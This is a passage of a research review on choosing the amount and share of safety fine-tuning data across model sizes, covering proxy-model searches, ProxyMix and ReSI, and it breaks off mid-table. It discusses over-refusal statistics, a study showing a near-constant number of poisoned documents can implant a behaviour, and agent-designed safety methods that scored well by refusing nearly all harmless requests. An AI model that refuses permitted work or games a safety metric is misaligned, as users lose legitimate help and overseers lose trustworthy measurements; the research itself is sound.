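Every example in these datasets was about safety, so the experiment varied the amount of safety data, not its share. It shows that two models of nearly the same size can react very differently to more safety data. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that a model's family matters more than its size for how easily training makes it safer. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B became safer than Qwen2.5-72B after only 1,000 examples.

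Kim and Kim's results also show the family difference, with Qwen2.5-72B less reluctant than Qwen2.5-7B in all three forms of response. If a developer used Llama models to learn how much to reduce the safety share for a larger model, they would therefore have little reason to apply the same reduction to Qwen.

### Why released models reveal little about size

Comparing released models is much cheaper than training new ones, and it covers more sizes. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 borderline prompts that human annotators had checked. The models included Llama 3 at five sizes from 1 to 405 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 at five sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion and Gemma 3 at three sizes from 1 to 27 billion. The paper mainly reports large differences between model families. DeepSeek-R1 complied with 88% of the prompts, while GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet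 complied with fewer than half. Because all the prompts were harmless, the comparison can't distinguish a model that judges requests well from one that answers almost anything.

Al Hasan and Biswas audited released models and found that refusal behaviour varied less within a family than between families, even across generations and sizes. They concluded that post-training (everything a developer does after pre-training) shapes refusal behaviour more than scale does. The statistical evidence is limited, because the audit included only a few generations of each family and the differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for false refusals and 0.14 for harmful compliance).

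| Model | False refusals, OR-Bench | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.1% | 15.7% |

In the audit, the larger Llama model refused far fewer harmless prompts than the smaller one and complied with more toxic ones. Si and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on the same examples. The results don't conflict, because the audit's models differed in post-training as well as size. Its larger model came from a later release, Llama 3.3, whereas Si and colleagues started from the pre-trained models and controlled the fine-tuning data themselves.

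Post-training can also completely hide an effect of size. If an 8-billion-parameter model needs twice the safety share of a 70-billion-parameter one to reach a 3% violation rate, and the developer gives each model the share it needs, both released models will have a 3% violation rate. Comparing them would show no effect of size because the developer had corrected for it. Meta adjusted its safety mixes in this way, so similar violation rates in two released Llama models are not evidence that one mix would have suited both.

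A comparison of released models could adjust for differences in the share of safety data if developers published those shares, but they seldom do. Even then, the models might differ in the quality of their safety data, the wording of their refusals or the number of training rounds. The audit is useful evidence of what developers have achieved at each size, but it doesn't show what would have happened if they had copied the mixture from one size to another.

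### Choices whose ranking survives a change of size

Some decisions about safety training seem to carry over from small models to large ones. In Kim and Kim's experiments, training on explanations alone gave the fewest false refusals on XSTest for every model from 2 to 72 billion parameters, beating the next best form of response by 18 to 28 percentage points. The other two forms were only 6 to 12 points apart, and their order changed from model to model. The full ranking therefore did not carry over, but a developer who used the smallest model in any of the three families would still have picked the right form of response for the largest.

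That success depends partly on how the developer weighs violations against false refusals. On Gemma-2-2B, explanations alone produced a 10% violation rate on MaliciousInstruct, compared with 1% for plain refusals. On Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 3% and 0%. A developer who counted a violation as four times as bad as a false refusal would choose plain refusals for the 2-billion-parameter model, where they score 64 against 74 (lower is better). The same developer would choose explanations alone for the 9-billion-parameter model, where they score 44 against 50. With violation rates from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, explanations alone would score better at both sizes.

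Si and colleagues found a similarly stable ranking across more models. They compared fine-tuning on plain refusals with fine-tuning on refusals that followed a short explanation of the request or its risks. With explanations written by GPT-4, the fine-tuned model answered more harmless prompts than with plain refusals in all 15 cases, on both XSTest and OR-Bench. GPT-4's explanations also worked better than the ones each model wrote for itself, in all 15 cases on XSTest and in 13 on OR-Bench.

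Si and colleagues say that larger models benefit more from explanations because they reason better. Their results partly support this. With GPT-4's explanations, the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered rose by 14 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 19 points for Llama-3.1-70B. The explanations were the right choice at both sizes, but after training on this mixture, the larger model still refused 14% of the harmless prompts, compared with 8% for the smaller one.

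*Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports another improvement that held for all three models tested, which ranged from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Before safety training, the researchers added a stage that made the models' internal representations of harmful and borderline prompts less alike. False refusals then fell on all five test sets for every model. The rate of safe responses rose by 9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell by 1 or 2 points for the two larger models.

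In the same paper, the researchers also added borderline prompts with helpful answers to the fine-tuning data, without the extra stage. On Qwen2.5-7B, this cut false refusals on OR-Bench from 66% to 47% and left the safety score unchanged. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it raised false refusals slightly, from 28% to 31%, while unsafe responses fell from 28% to 23%. A developer who used the smaller model as a proxy and scored false refusals on OR-Bench would have rejected an addition that cut them by 19 points on the larger model. These are single training runs, so the small rise may be noise, but the proxy still did not predict the larger model's improvement.

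A plausible reason for the difference is that better explanations and more distinct internal representations help a model separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which can improve results at any size. Changing the safety share mostly reduces one kind of error, answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones, while increasing the other. The best share therefore changes whenever model size affects how quickly either error rises or falls. Plausible shares also probably differ in their results by much less than the 18 to 28 points that separated the best form of response from the next, so a modest shift can change which share performs best.

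For Llama models, a share of safety data tuned on an 8-billion-parameter model will probably be too high for a 70-billion-parameter one, though it is less clear by how much. The main drawback would be that the larger model refuses harmless requests.

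## Share of safety data versus number of safety examples

A proxy run usually uses a smaller model and less data than the target run. Tang and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned each proxy on 100,000 examples and their target on 800,000. The same share of safety data therefore gives different numbers of safety examples. A 5% share is 500 examples in a dataset of 10,000 and 50,000 in a dataset of 1,000,000.

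Suppose a developer finds that a 5% share of safety data works best in a run with 10,000 examples. If refusals depend on the share, a run with 1,000,000 examples needs 50,000 safety examples. If they depend on the number of safety examples, 500 are enough and the right share is 0.05%. Refusals may also depend on how many times the model trains on safety examples, counting repeats. In that case, training ten times on 5,000 examples could have the same effect as training once on 50,000.

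Keeping the share fixed can give a large run far too much safety data. Suppose 1,000 safety examples reduce violations as far as possible, and any more only add false refusals. A search with 10,000 examples per run would then return a share of about 10%. In a run with a million examples, that share would supply 100,000 safety examples, a hundred times too many.

Researchers often don't distinguish the share of safety data from the number of safety examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites a study by Bianchi and colleagues as evidence that a share of about 5% is often enough. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* cites the same study as evidence that more than 2,000 safety examples increase over-refusal. In a dataset of a million examples, a 5% share would be 50,000 safety examples, which is 25 times the 2,000 threshold.

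Experiments can't fully separate them either, because changing the share also means changing the number of safety examples or the total number of examples.

### The same safety examples at different shares

The Manacá developers accidentally increased over-refusal, then reversed most of the increase by adding general data. This lowered the safety share from about 82% to under half, but the mix kept the same 1,539 refusals, so a change in their number can't explain the improvement.

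They then ran a more controlled scan, reported in October 2026. They kept the 1,539 refusals, used 280 benign requests with helpful answers, and varied general data from 10% to 60% of the mix. The table gives results for five of the six runs, with safety shares calculated from these numbers.

| General data | Safety share | Harmful prompts refused (of 16) | Harmless prompts refused (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
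| 10% | 76% | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 59% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 51% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 | 4 |

The fall from 11 wrongful refusals to 2 is probably real. The later rise to 4 could easily be chance, as could every difference in the column for harmful prompts. Each row also comes from a single training run. The total number of examples more than doubled between the first row and the last, so the extra general training may have helped along with the lower safety share.

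Diluting the safety data can also make a model less safe. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* fine-tuned three released assistants of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses, either alone or with 12,000 general examples. Adding the general data cut the safety share from 100% to 25% and raised the violation rate on WildJailbreak, a test set of jailbreaks, from 0.05% to 16% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.05% to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0% to 29% for Mistral-7B.

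The models trained on safety data alone often refused harmless requests, and two of the three scored below 10% on MMLU. Most of this damage disappeared with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The best share can therefore depend on the fine-tuning method, so a proxy should use the same method as the target.

### More safety examples at the same share

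*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment* began its November 2026 search with runs on safety data alone, so the share was 100% in each of them. Going from 600 to 1,000 examples cut the unsafe rate from 2.75% to 1.00%, but going on to 1,800 cut it only to 0.70%. Adding examples had no clear effect on the over-refusal rate, which stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%, a range that chance could produce with 500 test prompts.

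Borderline examples had a much larger effect on false refusals. With 1,200 safety examples, adding 600 borderline ones cut the over-refusal rate from 12.0% to 4.0%, and adding 1,200 cut it to 1.4%. The unsafe rate rose only from 0.85% to 1.10%, even though the safety share fell to 50%. The harmful test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, which may be why diluting the safety data raised the unsafe rate so little.

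The researchers settled on 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 others because larger numbers brought little improvement. They used these in a separate training stage, after the model had learned to follow instructions from 52,000 general examples. A developer who trains on everything together can't derive the right share from that figure, because 1,200 safety examples are half of the researchers' dataset but about 0.12% of one with a million general examples.

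Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) found a similar levelling off in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. They tried 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They concluded about 1,000 were enough for strong safety, with slightly more false refusals than at 100 and no loss of reasoning ability.

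Here, too, a few harmless examples mattered more for false refusals. The researchers normally trained on 1,000 safety examples and 100 harmless requests with helpful answers. The highest false refusal rate was 54.7% without those 100 requests and 12.0% with them. The effect may be smaller on other tests, because the harmless training requests and the test prompts both came from XSTest.

If the benefit of safety data levels off sooner than that of other data, the best share of safety data will fall as the dataset grows. *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning* (2023) found that mathematics and code kept improving with more data, while general abilities levelled off after about a thousand examples. It also found that the amount of data mattered more than the ratio, but it did not cover refusals.

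#### A hundred times as much data

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment* also includes a comparison much like shrinking a dataset for a proxy run. The researchers fine-tuned the same models on random samples of 2,400 examples from three safety datasets, and then on the full datasets. A random sample keeps roughly the same proportions as the full dataset. The table shows F1, the harmonic mean of the safe-response rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones (higher is better).

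| Dataset | Full size | Llama-3.1-8B: sample | Llama-3.1-8B: full | Qwen3.5-9B: sample | Qwen3.5-9B: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 64.3 | 67.0 | 76.9 | 74.0 |
| TRIDENT-Core | 26,000 | 67.8 | 65.5 | **77.3** | 75.8 |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | **71.5** | **79.4** | 76.6 | **79.7** |

The best-scoring sample came from the best full dataset for the Llama model but not for the Qwen model, where WildJailbreak ranked last as a sample and first as a full dataset. The three samples scored within a point of each other on Qwen, so more data broke a near-tie rather than clearly reversing the ranking. WildJailbreak is also far larger than the other two datasets and the only one that includes harmless requests.

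On the Llama model, using all of WildJailbreak lowered the average unsafe rate from 17.7% to 10.8% and the average over-refusal rate from 36.8% to 28.5%. In the two-distribution illustration, this means the model became better at separating harmful from harmless requests, with d′ rising from about 1.3 to 1.8. Under the illustration's assumptions, that would lower the best safety share from about 14% to 11%. Tuning the mixture on a proxy trained on too little data could therefore give too high a safety share, even if the proxy were as large as the target. Using a smaller proxy might add to the error.

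Adding safety examples doesn't always improve both rates. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that it made one Llama model refuse far more harmless prompts.

### Repeating the same examples

A developer who raises the safety share may run out of examples and have to repeat some. Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues (2025) tested repetition in *AnswerCarefully*, using a Japanese model with 13 billion parameters. They mixed about 132,000 general examples with a set of either 762 or 1,464 handwritten safety examples, either as it was or copied 16 times. The shares in the table are calculated from the dataset sizes.

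| Distinct safety examples | Copies of each | Safety share | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0% | 44.5% |
| 762 | 1 | 0.6% | 35.7% |
| 762 | 16 | 8.4% | 21.8% |
| 1,464 | 1 | 1.1% | 27.4% |
| 1,464 | 16 | 15.1% | 15.3% |

Adding more than 11,000 copies of the original 762 safety examples cut the violation rate by 14 percentage points, so the rate depends on more than the number of distinct examples. But a new example lowered the rate far more than a copy did, on average. Adding about 700 new examples cut it by 8 points.

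Suzuki and colleagues found no loss of usefulness on a general conversation benchmark, but they did not test borderline prompts. Their results therefore don't show whether copying safety examples causes more false refusals than adding new ones.

### Examples that differ in value

Two runs can have the same share of safety data, number of safety examples and number of passes over the data, yet produce very different models. In its main experiments, *DataRx* (August 2026) fine-tuned assistants on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and translation, adding one safety example for every hundred task examples, or about 70 to 100 per run. The average attack success rate for Llama-3-8B was 20% with no safety data, 59% with random examples from BeaverTails and 7.5% with random examples from Aegis. Adding more BeaverTails data made the results worse, so a developer tuning only the share of that data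 would have chosen to use none, even though the problem was the choice of dataset.

The value of an example also depends on the model. *DataRx* compared training on harmful requests that a model already refused with training on ones it still answered. With the same refusal sentence as the response, the second group led to fewer successful attacks on all three models tested. A larger model usually answers fewer harmful requests before this training. To use invented numbers, a pool of 500 examples might contain 200 useful ones for the proxy but only 50 for the target, so matching the number of examples does not guarantee the same effect.

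The best form for safety responses doesn't seem to depend on the amount of safety data. Kim and Kim tested safety sets of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples, and training on explanations alone gave the fewest false refusals at every size. A developer can probably choose the form of the responses with a small dataset, even if finding the best share of safety data requires a larger one.

### Evidence from data poisoning

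Research on data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful documents in a model's training data, indirectly supports the idea that the number of safety examples matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of documents needed to implant a behaviour stays nearly constant as models and their datasets grow. This result is only suggestive for safety data. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. The implanted behaviours were also narrow, and the rest of the training data did little to counteract them. Refusal, by contrast, has to cover many kinds of harmful request, while most of the other data trains the model to answer.

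### What a search should hold fixed

The safest approach is to shrink only the model and fine-tune the proxy on as much data as the target will use. The share, the number of examples and the number of passes then all match the target's, so the developer doesn't need to know which matters most. A proxy with a tenth of the target's parameters would need about a tenth of the compute per run, which makes it practical to compare five shares, though a search over a hundred mixtures would still take a lot of compute.

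If the dataset has to shrink too, the developer should hold the share of safety data fixed, along with the balance between harmful and borderline requests and the number of passes. In the Manacá scan, false refusals changed a great deal with the mix while the number of refusals stayed the same. In the November 2026 sweep, false refusals barely changed as the number of safety examples tripled. Keeping the number of safety examples fixed would reduce their share to 0.05% in the million-example run, and the jailbreak results suggest that heavy dilution weakens refusals.

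The small run should contain enough safety examples for violations to level off. If that takes about 1,000 examples, a 5% share requires a dataset of at least 20,000, and a 2% share requires at least 50,000. The developer can then repeat the best few mixtures with two or three times as much data. If the best safety share falls, the share from the small run is probably too high for the full dataset.

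The figure of 1,000 is uncertain because the two studies behind it used little or no general data. In the experiment by Suzuki and colleagues, violations were still common with 1,464 safety examples, which made up about 1% of the mix. No published study seems to have varied the safety share and the total amount of data independently, at more than one model size, while measuring both violations and false refusals. Testing three shares, two dataset sizes and two model sizes would take only twelve runs, or thirty-six with three random seeds for each.

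## Trials that carried a small-model recipe to a larger model and measured refusals

*Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (Shihab, Afrin and Sharma, 2026) reports what seems to be the only published experiment that learned data proportions on a small model, used them to train a larger one, and measured how often the larger model refused both harmful and harmless requests. Its method, ProxyMix, addresses a slightly different problem from choosing a safety share. Developers often fine-tune a model on one subject after another, such as code and then mathematics, and each round can erase some of what the model learned before, including its refusals. They usually counter this with replay, which means mixing examples from earlier rounds into later ones. ProxyMix uses a small model to learn how much of each earlier round to replay, and when.

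The proxies came from Pythia, a family of open research models. In the main experiment, the proxy had 410 million parameters and the target, Llama-3-8B, was about twenty times as large.

### How the ProxyMix controller works

The controller is a small neural network, separate from the language model it steers. Every 50 training steps it receives four kinds of input:

- the validation loss on the current task and on each earlier one
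- the change in each of those losses since the last decision
- which task is current
- how far training on that task has progressed

The controller then outputs a weight for the current task and for each earlier one. The weights sum to one and set the data mixture for the next 50 steps. The controller gets no information about future tasks.

Losses are usually lower on the large target model than on the small proxy, which could mislead a controller trained on the proxy. ProxyMix therefore subtracts each loss's running average and divides by its running standard deviation. If the loss on safety data has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the proxy and 0.1 on the target, a loss 0.2 above its average on the proxy gives the controller the same input as a loss 0.1 above its average on the target.

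The controller learns by reinforcement learning over 200 complete fine-tuning sequences on the proxy. Its reward at each decision is

r = −Δℓ − λF + βS

where Δℓ is the change in the current task's normalised loss, F is the average rise in loss on earlier tasks (counting any fall as zero), and S is a safety score. The constants λ and β set how much forgetting and safety matter. The safety score is

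S = (fraction of harmful prompts refused) − γ × (fraction of harmless prompts refused)

where γ sets the penalty for false refusals. The harmless test prompts include borderline ones.

The developer then freezes the trained controller and uses it to steer the target's fine-tuning. The controller adjusts the mixture in response to the target's own validation losses, so the target's mixture can differ from the proxy's. ProxyMix is therefore more flexible than copying a fixed safety share from one model to another.

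### Whether small and large models forget the same tasks

The method assumes that the tasks a small model forgets most are also the ones a large model forgets most, which Shihab and colleagues call forgetting mirroring. To test this, they trained proxies and targets on the same five task sequences with the same simple form of replay. They measured forgetting as the fraction of a task's score that the model lost between finishing that task and finishing a later one. They compared how the tasks ranked by forgetting at the two sizes.

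| Proxy | Target | Rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6.9 billion | 0.81 | 0.70 to 0.89 |
| 410 million | 6.9 billion | 0.90 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 billion | 0.89 | 0.80 to 0.94 |

These correlations are high, but they rest on little data, since a sequence of four tasks gives only six measurements of forgetting. Some of the agreement may also be easy to achieve, because models of either size have more time to forget earlier tasks.

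The test also ranks tasks, but a search for a safety share has to rank mixtures. Refusals could be the first behavior to degrade in both the proxy and the target, yet preserving them could take very different amounts of safety data in each.

### Refusals after safety training

One of the five sequences began with safety training and continued with code, creative writing and mathematics. The table shows how Llama-3-8B behaved after this sequence under different replay methods.

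| Replay method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% replay | 58.7% | 89.1% |
| Random, 30% replay | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| Fixed DoReMi mixture from a proxy | 69.4% | 87.6% |
| InsCL (sets replay according to task similarity) | 74.8% | 87.2% |
| ProxyMix controller from a proxy | 81.2% | 88.3% |
| Controller trained on the target | 82.5% | 88.1% |

Raising random replay from 10% to 30% made the model refuse more harmful prompts and more harmless ones, as a larger safety share usually does. With the ProxyMix controller, which was trained on a 410-million-parameter model, it refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than with 30% replay. The results were within 1.3 percentage points of those from a controller trained directly on Llama-3-8B. A rule learned on a small model can therefore preserve the refusals of a much larger one.

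Using the fixed DoReMi mixture is closest to how a developer would set a safety share. With it, the target model, Llama-3-8B, had a refusal rate on harmful prompts 13 points lower than with the controller trained on the target. This gap doesn't measure only how badly proportions transfer between sizes. It may also reflect that the fixed mixture couldn't change during training and that DoReMi chose it by loss, without counting refusals. A fair test of transfer would compare it with the best fixed mixture for Llama-3-8B, which the researchers did not look for.

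Two variations on ProxyMix suggest that both handicaps matter. The first replaced the controller's changing weights with their average, and the safety score, averaged over all five sequences, fell from 85.8 to 79.0, about the same as DoReMi's 79.2. The pattern of changing weights shows why timing might help. The controller replayed a lot of safety data just after the safety round, less during code, and more again during creative writing, when changes in style began to weaken the refusals.

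The second variation removed the safety score from the reward, so the controller learned from loss alone. The average safety score fell to 78.4, slightly below DoReMi's, but the controller preserved the model's other abilities much better than DoReMi did, with an average accuracy of 65.7% against 62.9%. This result is the best evidence in the study that a search on small models should measure refusals directly. It also suggests that a 410-million-parameter proxy can provide useful information about refusals, even though most research on them uses larger models.

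#### Gaps in the evidence

The overall safety scores don't match the published formula, so they need some caution. In the sequence that began with safety training, ProxyMix has a safety score of 85.3, but its model refused only 81.2% of harmful prompts. The formula subtracts a penalty from the refusal rate, which can't produce a score above 81.2, so the researchers must have calculated it in some other way. Readers can't tell how much of the fall to 78.4 came from more violations and how much from more false refusals. The other four sequences contained no safety training, so the controller had no safety data to replay in them.

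The estimate of computation is also puzzling. Shihab and colleagues estimate that training the controller on the proxy takes 1.4 times as much computation as one target run, and that training it on the target takes about 120 times as much. But 200 runs of a model a twentieth of the size would normally take about ten times as much computation as one target run. The method would still need far less computation than training the controller on the target, though perhaps the reduction is smaller than the fiftyfold one they report.

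The main limitation of ProxyMix for setting a safety share is that it preserves refusals the model has already learned. Safety was the only task in the first round, so it received all the weight by default. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much safety data a model needs to learn to refuse while it is also learning everything else.

The results come from three random seeds and five task sequences. Shihab and colleagues used the same controller to steer Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B, where it improved accuracy and reduced forgetting compared with random replay, but they did not report refusals for those models. They found weaker agreement between proxy and target on medical and legal tasks, which they attribute to the small model's lack of specialised knowledge. The same problem could affect safety data, since a small proxy may lack the knowledge to recognise, say, a dangerous chemistry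 question.

### Transferring the order of training

Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, also transferred a mixture that changed during training. They set a minimum level for each of several skills and gave more training to the skills furthest below their minimums. They recorded the sequence of mixtures on a 70-million-parameter model and replayed it on a 12-billion-parameter model.

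In a test with five groups of academic subjects, the larger model reached every minimum in 60.3% fewer training rounds than with equal amounts of each subject. The reduction was only 10.3% when the sequence of mixtures was averaged into one fixed mixture, and 6.0% when the sequence was reversed. As in ProxyMix, most of the benefit came from changing the mixture at the right time.

The skills covered simple reasoning puzzles, academic subjects and language understanding, but not safety, and the researchers measured progress by loss. Minimum levels would suit safety goals, such as a violation rate below 3% and a false refusal rate below 5%. However, the method treats each skill separately and doesn't model interference between them. Since these two goals conflict, it might keep switching between them without reaching either.

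Choi and colleagues also ran RegMix on the 70-million-parameter model with increasing numbers of trials. More trials found better mixtures for the small model, but these were not consistently better for the 12-billion-parameter one. This comparison used only three seeds. If the same happened with safety data, a developer who ran more trials on the small model could end up with a safety share that suited it better but was no improvement for the large model.

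### Open recipes reused at several sizes

Some developers publish both their training data and their safety scores. When they train models of two sizes with the same recipe, the results form a natural experiment.

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The institute used a very similar recipe at all three sizes, with lower learning rates for the larger models. After supervised fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.4% on XSTest, a test of refusals, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 91.1%. On WildGuardTest, which also tests refusals, they scored 99.2% and 99.1%.

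These results are weak evidence that one safety share can suit both sizes, partly because they cover only one share at each size. The WildGuardTest scores are also so close to 100% that they leave little room for a difference. The XSTest score combines correct refusals of harmful prompts with correct answers to harmless ones, so a larger model could refuse more of both and still get a similar total. Si and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Llama models of these two sizes on the same data.

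When the developers removed the safety data from the 8-billion-parameter model's mix, the model's average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following changed by less than half a percentage point. The safety data therefore had little effect on the small model's general ability, so a developer choosing a share for it would mainly have to weigh violations against false refusals.

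Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) later filtered the rest of the same dataset in *Follow the Gradient*, removing the 20% of examples that pushed a model's parameters most strongly towards unsafe responses. Many of these looked harmless, such as arithmetic problems told as stories. The researchers then fine-tuned three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on what remained. At both scales, an automated attack that appends a specially generated string to harmful requests succeeded less often, by up to 22%.

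This is encouraging evidence that removing harmful influences from general data helps at more than one model size, but it is weaker evidence about the safety share. Removing a fifth of the data raises the share of any remaining safety examples, by as much as a quarter if none were removed. The attack also doesn't measure false refusals.

#### Why final safety scores can mislead

Olmo 3 is another possible natural experiment, because its 7- and 32-billion-parameter reasoning models were trained with almost the same share of safety data. A fair comparison would test both models right after supervised fine-tuning, since later training also changes how often they refuse.

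Results for the two 7-billion-parameter versions show how large these later changes can be. Instruct answers directly, while Think reasons first. Ettinger and colleagues tested both on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and on XSTest. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports unsafe response rates for the same models on two other collections, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Higher scores are better in the first two columns of results, and lower scores in the last two.

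| Version | Stage | HarmBench score | XSTest score | SORRY-Bench: unsafe | AILuminate: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | After supervised fine-tuning | 87.7% | 91.3% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct | Final | 94.9% | 93.2% | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think | After supervised fine-tuning | 67.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think | Final | 75.4% | 90.9% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Later training made the Instruct version safer on HarmBench but doubled its unsafe rate on AILuminate. A developer who compared only final models could mistake an effect of this later training for an effect of the fine-tuning mix, and could reach opposite conclusions depending on the benchmark.

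### Safety methods found by AI agents

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a much larger search on small models. AI agents designed training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks, and tested each method by training a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes. The researchers then retried the best method for each behaviour on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and it still helped in all ten cases.

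Only the jailbreak method directly concerns refusals, and its trial involved the smallest increase in model size. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), the agents developed the method on a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi model, where it closed 67% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. The researchers then tried it on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and measured the result with StrongREJECT, which scores how much harmful help a model gives. The method worked in both model families, but the second model was only about 1.8 times as large as the first, so the trial is a weak test of whether the method works at larger scales.

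The method that transferred also involved more than a data mixture. Across all ten behaviours, about three quarters of the agents' methods used training examples that the model generated itself. A larger model would have generated different examples, so the same method would have trained it on different data.

#### High safety scores from refusing everything

A follow-up experiment on jailbreaks shows that a search measuring only responses to harmful requests can favor models that also refuse harmless ones. Three teams of agents each tried to improve the Phi model's score on a single test. A separate check rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On StrongREJECT, the rejected methods closed 95% of the gap to a perfect score on average, compared with 43% for those that passed. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests, far below the 58% needed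 to pass.

The best methods that passed the check didn't generalise either. On tests the agents had not used in their search, the average change from the original model was close to zero. If a developer tunes a safety share against one set of harmful requests, the search could likewise favour models that refuse too much, and its result might not hold for other kinds of request.

The same conflict appeared when the researchers ran week-long searches directly on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. On the 32-billion-parameter model, they rejected 73 of 340 attempts, 69 of them at least partly because over-refusal increased. The best accepted attempt closed 9% of the gap for providing help with harmful activities, while a rejected one closed 43%. On the 72-billion-parameter model, every attempt that scored higher than the best accepted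 one failed the over-refusal check.

#### How much the data mixture can achieve

Chen and colleagues also tested how much agents could achieve by changing only the data. They studied flattery, meaning agreement with a user's false beliefs, in a model with 2 billion parameters. The agents' best method closed 6% of the gap when they could only select and mix public datasets for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and 26% when they could use any training method. Most of the improvement came from a different training objective, in which the model learned to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself.

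If the same were true of refusals, even a perfect search over safety shares would miss most of the available improvement. But that finding covers one behaviour on one small model, with a single run for each condition. Data alone worked better on a much stronger model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. An agent that could only create training data used about 2,400 examples to raise that model's overall safety score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. It did so by testing more than 50 candidate datasets on the large model rather than on a smaller proxy.

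## Searching on the large model, or correcting the small-model answer

A developer who searches for a mixture on the target model itself doesn't need the result to carry over from a smaller model, but each trial takes more compute. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The researchers used an automated system to find a recipe that would make each of four finished assistants safer. A recipe consists of a source of harmful prompts, a training method, a data mixture and training settings.

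### How ReSI narrows the search

Each round starts with attacks on the current model. The system keeps the prompts that drew harmful answers and runs a short pilot of each recipe, which pairs an attack source with a training method. Each pilot trains the model on 512 successful attacks. The supervised pilots last 128 updates, a quarter of the usual full run. The system then ranks the recipes by how much they lower the violation rate on 128 held-out requests.

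Giving every source the same number of examples makes the pilots comparable. But Zheng, Jin and colleagues (2026), who applied ReSI to a 35-billion-parameter model in *Safin-1.5*, point out that it can understate the value of a large source. A pilot uses nearly all of a source of 600 attacks but only a small fraction of one with 10,000. ReSI therefore picks one recipe that had a modest gain and many unused attacks, and repeats its pilot with 2,048 attacks. The best two recipes then go on to full training with all the successful attacks from their source.

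A fully trained model must then meet three conditions. Its violation rate must be lower than the current model's. The fraction of harmless requests it answers and its score on an instruction-following test must each be no more than three percentage points below the original model's. Using the original model as the baseline for these two measures prevents small losses from adding up over several rounds.

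When a recipe fails, the system revises it and trains again, up to three times. If the model refuses too many harmless requests, the system writes a harmless counterpart to each harmful prompt and samples these two or three times as often. If instruction following has gotten worse, it adds 15% or 20% general data, or halves the learning rate or the number of updates. It can also continue with reinforcement learning. The system starts the next round from the passing model with the largest drop in violations.

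The pilots therefore determine the attack source and the training method, while the system adjusts the mixture only in full runs. This division is sensible because the best form of safety response seems to carry over to large models more reliably than the best share of safety data. The system stops revising a recipe once it passes the gate, so the final mixture is good enough but not necessarily the best.

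With three attack sources and three training methods, one round can include nine pilots, one larger probe and up to sixteen full runs. The runs take little compute because they only add safety training to a finished assistant. The largest used 18,579 examples, less than 1% as many as Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. A developer who teaches refusals in a short separate stage may have enough compute to search on the target model, but one who mixes safety data into the whole of fine-tuning would have to repeat a much longer run for every candidate mixture.

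### Results on four models

The table shows each model before and after ReSI. The violation rates come from WildJailbreak and X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack test that the researchers did not use in training. A response counts as a violation only if a judge model classifies it as completely fulfilling the harmful request, so these rates exclude partly harmful answers.

| Model | Violations, WildJailbreak | Violations, X-Teaming | False refusals, XSTest | Instruction following |
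|---|---|---|---|---|
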